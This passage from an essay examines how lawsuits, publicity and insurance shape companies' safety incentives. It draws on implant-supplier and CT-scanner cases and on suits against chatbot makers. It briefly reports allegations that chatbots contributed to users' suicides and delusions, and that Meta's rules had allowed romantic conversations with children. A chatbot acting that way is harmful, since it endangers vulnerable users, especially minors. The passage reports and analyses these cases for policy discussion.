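Being sued can deter a company even if it never loses. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give the example of Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt in 1990 because its products had failed. Patients then filed more than 600 suits in 44 states against DuPont, which had earned only a few thousand dollars from supplying the implants' plastic. DuPont won them all, but it took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

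DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers of such plastics were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly citing fear of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers had not changed their policies. They left out the types of implant involved in the suits so that those products' failures would not affect the result. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell about 35% below the level they would have reached if they had kept pace with the other patents, according to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, in which Galasso and Luo summarise their work.

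Legal costs affected suppliers as false findings of causation do in the error model. DuPont could not avoid them by making better plastic, so it left the market, and heart valves and pacemakers became harder to develop too. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials if they take no part in designing, testing or selling the implants. A company that supplies a general AI model to hundreds of small medical apps might also withdraw if it earned little from them and faced suits over each one. But a patent count measures invention rather than benefit to patients, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

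Liability can also encourage invention. Galasso and Luo found about 15% fewer medical device patents in states that capped malpractice damages, probably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that helped them avoid mistakes. An earlier study of large manufacturers in the 1980s found that those with higher liability costs did more research, except where the costs were very high. Liability therefore seems to favour safer technology until it makes staying in business too expensive.

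Liability can reduce safety if juries are harsher on new risks than on familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does product liability make us safer* argues that this bias discourages new products even when they are safer than the old ones. If a robotaxi caused half as many crashes as a human driver but each crash led to three times as much in damages, its maker would pay 50 percent more in total than the human driver would.

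### What AI developers changed after being sued

AI developers have made several safety changes soon after families sued them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in October 2024, and within two months the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. A year later it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025, and launched them about five weeks later.

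The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but the companies faced other pressures at about the same time. The *New York Times* published the Raines' story on the day they sued. Before OpenAI launched its controls, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI announced its age limit the day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

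Publicity can be enough to make companies improve safety, even if no court finds them liable. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Galasso and Luo found a similar response to accidents with CT scanners. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The courts cleared the scanners' manufacturers because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. Even so, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other features of such machines.

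Comparing AI developers that families had sued with developers they hadn't could underestimate the effect of lawsuits, because a company that sees a rival in court may also improve its products. Scanner makers that had no part in the accidents improved theirs. A better test might use suits that received little press coverage, if researchers could find enough of them.

The companies made these changes when no court had found that a chatbot had caused an injury. They were reacting to the lawsuits and the attention they drew. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that juries will be inaccurate, but it means a mistaken accusation could prompt a change as readily as a sound one.

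Age limits also show how false blame can distort a company's choice of precautions. In the earlier example, suppose teenagers suffer 3 of the 10 injuries the product causes and 40 of the 90 it doesn't. Excluding teenagers would prevent $3 million of harm and save the developer $13.8 million in damages, including $12 million for illnesses the product didn't cause. A safeguard that prevented all 10 injuries would save it only $6 million. The developer therefore has a stronger incentive to exclude a group that often falls ill than to make the product safer for everyone. Character.AI may still have been right to exclude children, who are probably more vulnerable, but an age limit doesn't protect adults, who have also sued over suicides and delusions.

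### How insurers treat AI

Insurance can make erratic verdicts less damaging to companies by spreading the cost of each award among many of them. Each company pays a predictable premium. If the insurer charges less for a safer model, the developer gets a financial reward for safety without waiting years for a verdict. A flat premium, like equal contributions to a compensation fund, would not provide that reward.

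Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude injuries arising from generative AI. Other insurers sell policies that specifically cover mistakes by AI systems.

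Insurers' caution is understandable. They have almost no verdicts to help them estimate what a chatbot injury will cost, and a fault in one widely used model could injure people in thousands of places at once. Car insurers, by contrast, have decades of crash records, and one driver's crash seldom makes another's more likely.

An insurance exclusion leaves the company to pay its own damages, which may strengthen a rich developer's incentive to take care. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model might go bankrupt after one large award, so its incentive is limited by what it owns. Weil's proposal that developers must insure before they deploy a dangerous model would address this, but it depends on insurers being able to tell a safer model from a riskier one. If insurers set premiums mainly from past verdicts, the premiums would reflect the courts' mistakes about causation.
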